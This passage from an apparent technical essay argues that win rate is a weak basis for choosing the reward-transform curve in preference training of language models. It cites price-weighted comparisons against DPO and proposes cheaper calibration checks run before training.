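Many developers would say that the assumptions behind a curve don't matter if the transform produces a better model. They set learning rates and λ without a theory, and training never reaches the exponential solution on which much of the theory depends. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that satisfaction is hard to measure directly but can be estimated from preferences between goods or lotteries. They still chose their curve by results, running a grid search and keeping the settings with the highest average of two win rates.

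The reply is partly right, because the assumptions are approximations and a curve can help even if all of them fail slightly. A comparison at matched KL divergence, like that of Wang and colleagues, tests the transform as a whole and could reveal problems that nobody thought to check for.

Win rate is a weak basis for choosing a curve because it counts each prompt once, so repairing a spelling error counts as much as repairing medical advice. The curve changes how training trades off such prompts against each other. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their human labels, the price-based method favoured the preferred response on 51.6% of held-out pairs and DPO on 51.1%. Weighting the pairs by price widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, DPO was ahead by 11 points. They give no standard errors for these figures, so the exact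 gaps are uncertain, but an unweighted win rate would have missed most of the difference between the two methods. A curve chosen by win rate could likewise be too concave or not concave enough.

A curve that works in practice has also been shown to work only for one combination of reward model, raters, task and λ. Retraining the reward model for longer can change the scale, and moving from chat to proofs can change how much the best answers matter, so the developer then has to repeat the comparison. Wang and colleagues' sweep for helpfulness alone took 16 training runs of 20,000 steps each, whereas measuring the error in ten score groups takes about 4,000 judgements on a partly trained policy, and refitting the scale takes only comparisons that the developer already has. These checks can rule out a bad curve before the training runs begin, though they can't show that a curve will work.
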